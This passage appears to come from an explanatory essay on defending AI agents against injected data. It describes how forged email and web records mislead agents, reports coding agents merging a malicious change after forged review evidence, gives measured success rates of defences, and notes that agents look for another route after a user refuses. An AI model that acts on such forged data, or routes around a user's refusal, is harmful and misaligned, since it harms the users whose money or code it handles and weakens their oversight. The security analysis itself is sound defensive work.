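A fixed plan limits which steps an agent takes, but an attacker may only need to change the data those steps use. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details, then tells it on Tuesday to pay. If an attacker has replaced the account number, the agent follows the plan but pays the wrong person. The document need not contain any instructions to the agent, so even a model that resisted all embedded instructions would still make the payment.

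SPA keeps the label on the stored number, so the software can still trace it to an outside invoice on Tuesday. This helps only if the payment policy has a rule for such numbers. A company could allow payments to accounts already in its records and require a separate check for new ones, which would let most legitimate invoices through.

Choi and colleagues describe a subtler attack, which they call agent data injection. When an agent fetches an email, it receives a record in which the mail system supplies the sender's name and the sender supplies the text. The attacker writes text that imitates the layout of such a record. Ordinary software still reads the email correctly, but the model may interpret part of the text as a second message from someone the buyer trusts, such as her finance director. The agent then continues with her task using forged facts.

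The attack worked on all six standalone models that Choi and colleagues tested, at rates of 31.3% to 43.3% for structured records such as emails and 33.3% to 100% for web pages. It also worked on commercial products. In one demonstration, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI treated text in a proposed code change as evidence that they had already reviewed the code, then merged a malicious change. All three companies acknowledged the reports.

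In the AgentDojo test, 49.1% of 108 data injection attacks succeeded against the GPT-5.2 agent without extra defences, although it resisted nearly all embedded instructions. Most defences helped only in part:

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Filters incoming text for instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Uses a model to check whether actions fit the request | 45.4% |
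| IsolateGPT | Plans before it executes | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Makes genuine records harder to imitate | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Separates planning from reading | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal setting | Adds labels and policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | Applies rules to tool calls | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict setting | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Filters failed because there was no instruction to find, and checks on the agent's purpose failed because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. CaMeL's normal setting did little better than the version without policies because of a bug. When the reading model extracted a value, the software lost the label marking it as untrusted, so the value passed the policies. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's designers. Even a sound design depends on correct code and well-written policies.

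Only the strict setting stopped every attack, but it also had by far the lowest completion rate of the defences for which Choi and colleagues state one. Agents completed 81.4% of tasks with Progent and 83.3% with random field names, close to the 86.5% without extra defences. A company might reasonably choose either for an agent that prepares summaries, but neither is enough to protect payments, because more than 20% of attacks still succeeded against each.

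### When the next step depends on the document

If the buyer asks her agent to complete a tender form according to the notes on it, no planner can list the steps without reading the notes. The notes may require a certificate from one folder, a price in another currency and a copy sent to an address she has never seen. The same is true of fixing a bug from a bug report or handling messages that arrived overnight.

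A program can include choices, so a planner could prepare for the notes it expects, such as a request for a price in dollars, but not for a request nobody foresaw. SPA's planner runs once per request and never revises the plan after a failure, because letting it react to results would give an attacker a way to influence it. Systems that let the agent choose its steps as it goes, such as those of Wen and Zhao and their colleagues, handle more of these tasks but have to judge each new step.

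Judging steps one at a time can miss forbidden sequences. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action allowed by itself can complete a sequence the user has forbidden. Copilot Cowork's leak happened this way, through steps that were each permitted. To prevent this, a policy would have to consider what the agent had already done with the data, which is much harder than checking a recipient against a list.

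### Asking a person

Meta's rule allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions, so the rule's protection for the most dangerous tasks depends on how well people check those actions. Approval suits a change of bank account, because such changes are rare enough to deserve attention and the buyer can phone the firm on the number in last year's contract, which the attacker doesn't control. It also suits a first email to a new recipient, because the buyer can see the address and attachments and usually knows whether she has dealt with that person.

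The request for approval should show facts that ordinary software has recorded, such as the old and new account numbers and the file the new one came from, because the agent's explanation may repeat the attacker's story. The three coding agents asked the user for permission before merging the malicious code, but the reasoning they showed relied on the forged record and made the merge look safe. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the 108 data injection attacks to a person and gave the correct reason for only one of them.

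Approval works much worse for routine actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But in a test with commands known to be dangerous, testers caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, which appears to be relaying Anthropic's own comparison. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

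An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands but missed 116, and an attacker who could practise on it would probably find more that it misses. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison with humans, since most of its subscription plans now let the classifier decide by default. But the fall in human performance over a session fits what other studies report about habit.

In the invented example of an agent that can change payments, the expected loss was €9,000 a year. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the bad changes would reduce it to about €7,800. If a phone call to the firm caught 90%, the loss would fall to €900. The buyer can make such a call for a few changes a month, but not for every file her agent opens.

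People often stop reading permission prompts when there are too many. In a study of 16 users of AI agents, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three read the prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt told them too little to judge the effect. For instance, a prompt may show a script's name but not what the script will do. The reports show how approval fails, but not how often, because people rarely report a prompt that worked.

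Approval prompts fail partly because of the conditions people work under. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, and shouldn't count as growing trust. It also notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. So if the buyer refuses a command, the software has to block the effect she objected to, or the agent may soon propose another command that achieves it.

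Approval also takes time. Anthropic says that business customers who let the classifier decide complete about 25% more pull requests than others. The figure is the company's own, and the teams that adopted the feature may already have been more productive.

Companies can keep user approval but ask for it less often by having users approve a whole plan at once. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with the 3% of individual prompts they don't approve. This suggests they read plans more carefully, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. Companies can also offer limited standing permissions, such as allowing email only to company addresses. In the *Options, Not Clicks* study, participants chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often when the software offered suitable ones.

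*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the trade-offs in granting an agent permissions. Unlimited standing permissions reduce user fatigue but quietly widen what the agent may do. Automatic approval inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access, keeps the limits in place only if the sandbox is set up correctly. *Are You Sure?* (2026) found that many of the 303 people it tested were vulnerable to deception that reached them through an agent. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort. Warnings that interrupt a user fifty times a day would soon become routine, so interruptions suit only the few actions that can do serious harm.

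### Permissions, destinations and undo

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. To compare the bids, the buyer's agent needs the tender folder for a few weeks but doesn't need her mailbox. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid login doesn't determine which actions an agent is authorised to take. David C recommends giving a model that processes someone's text only that person's privileges, a stricter version that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A model reading the supplier's proposal then couldn't see rival bids, as in the map-reduce design. But someone has to define the access for each task, and an agent may still do more than the user asked within those limits.

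A read-only mode lets an agent search and answer but not change anything. It would prevent the agent from changing the payment details in the supplier records and stop an embedded instruction from copying itself into new company files. The agent can still draft an email or a corrected record for the buyer to send or save herself. Read-only access doesn't stop data from leaking through a web address, as it did in EchoLeak. It also leaves the buyer with the slanted comparison and can't stop her from copying the supplier's false figures into the records herself.

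Outbound restrictions limit where data can go. Meta suggests letting an agent email only trusted recipients and open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has built itself. An app should also not automatically load external images in an answer. These limits work even when the model has obeyed the attacker, but they need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. A list of approved recipients also doesn't stop an agent from putting data in a shared folder that a partner can open, so the limits have to cover every place that outsiders can read.

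Being able to undo an agent's changes limits the damage if someone notices them in time. A company can keep earlier versions of files, hold deleted items for a month and delay the first payment to a new account by a few days. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests having permission prompts show whether an action can be reversed and ask for extra confirmation when it can't. A leak can't be undone, so sending data out deserves stricter limits than editing a file. To undo anything, the company must also know what the agent changed. David C advises logging tool calls, and possibly everything the model reads and writes. This advice also includes investigating failed calls, because an attacker usually has to refine the text and early attempts may leave traces.
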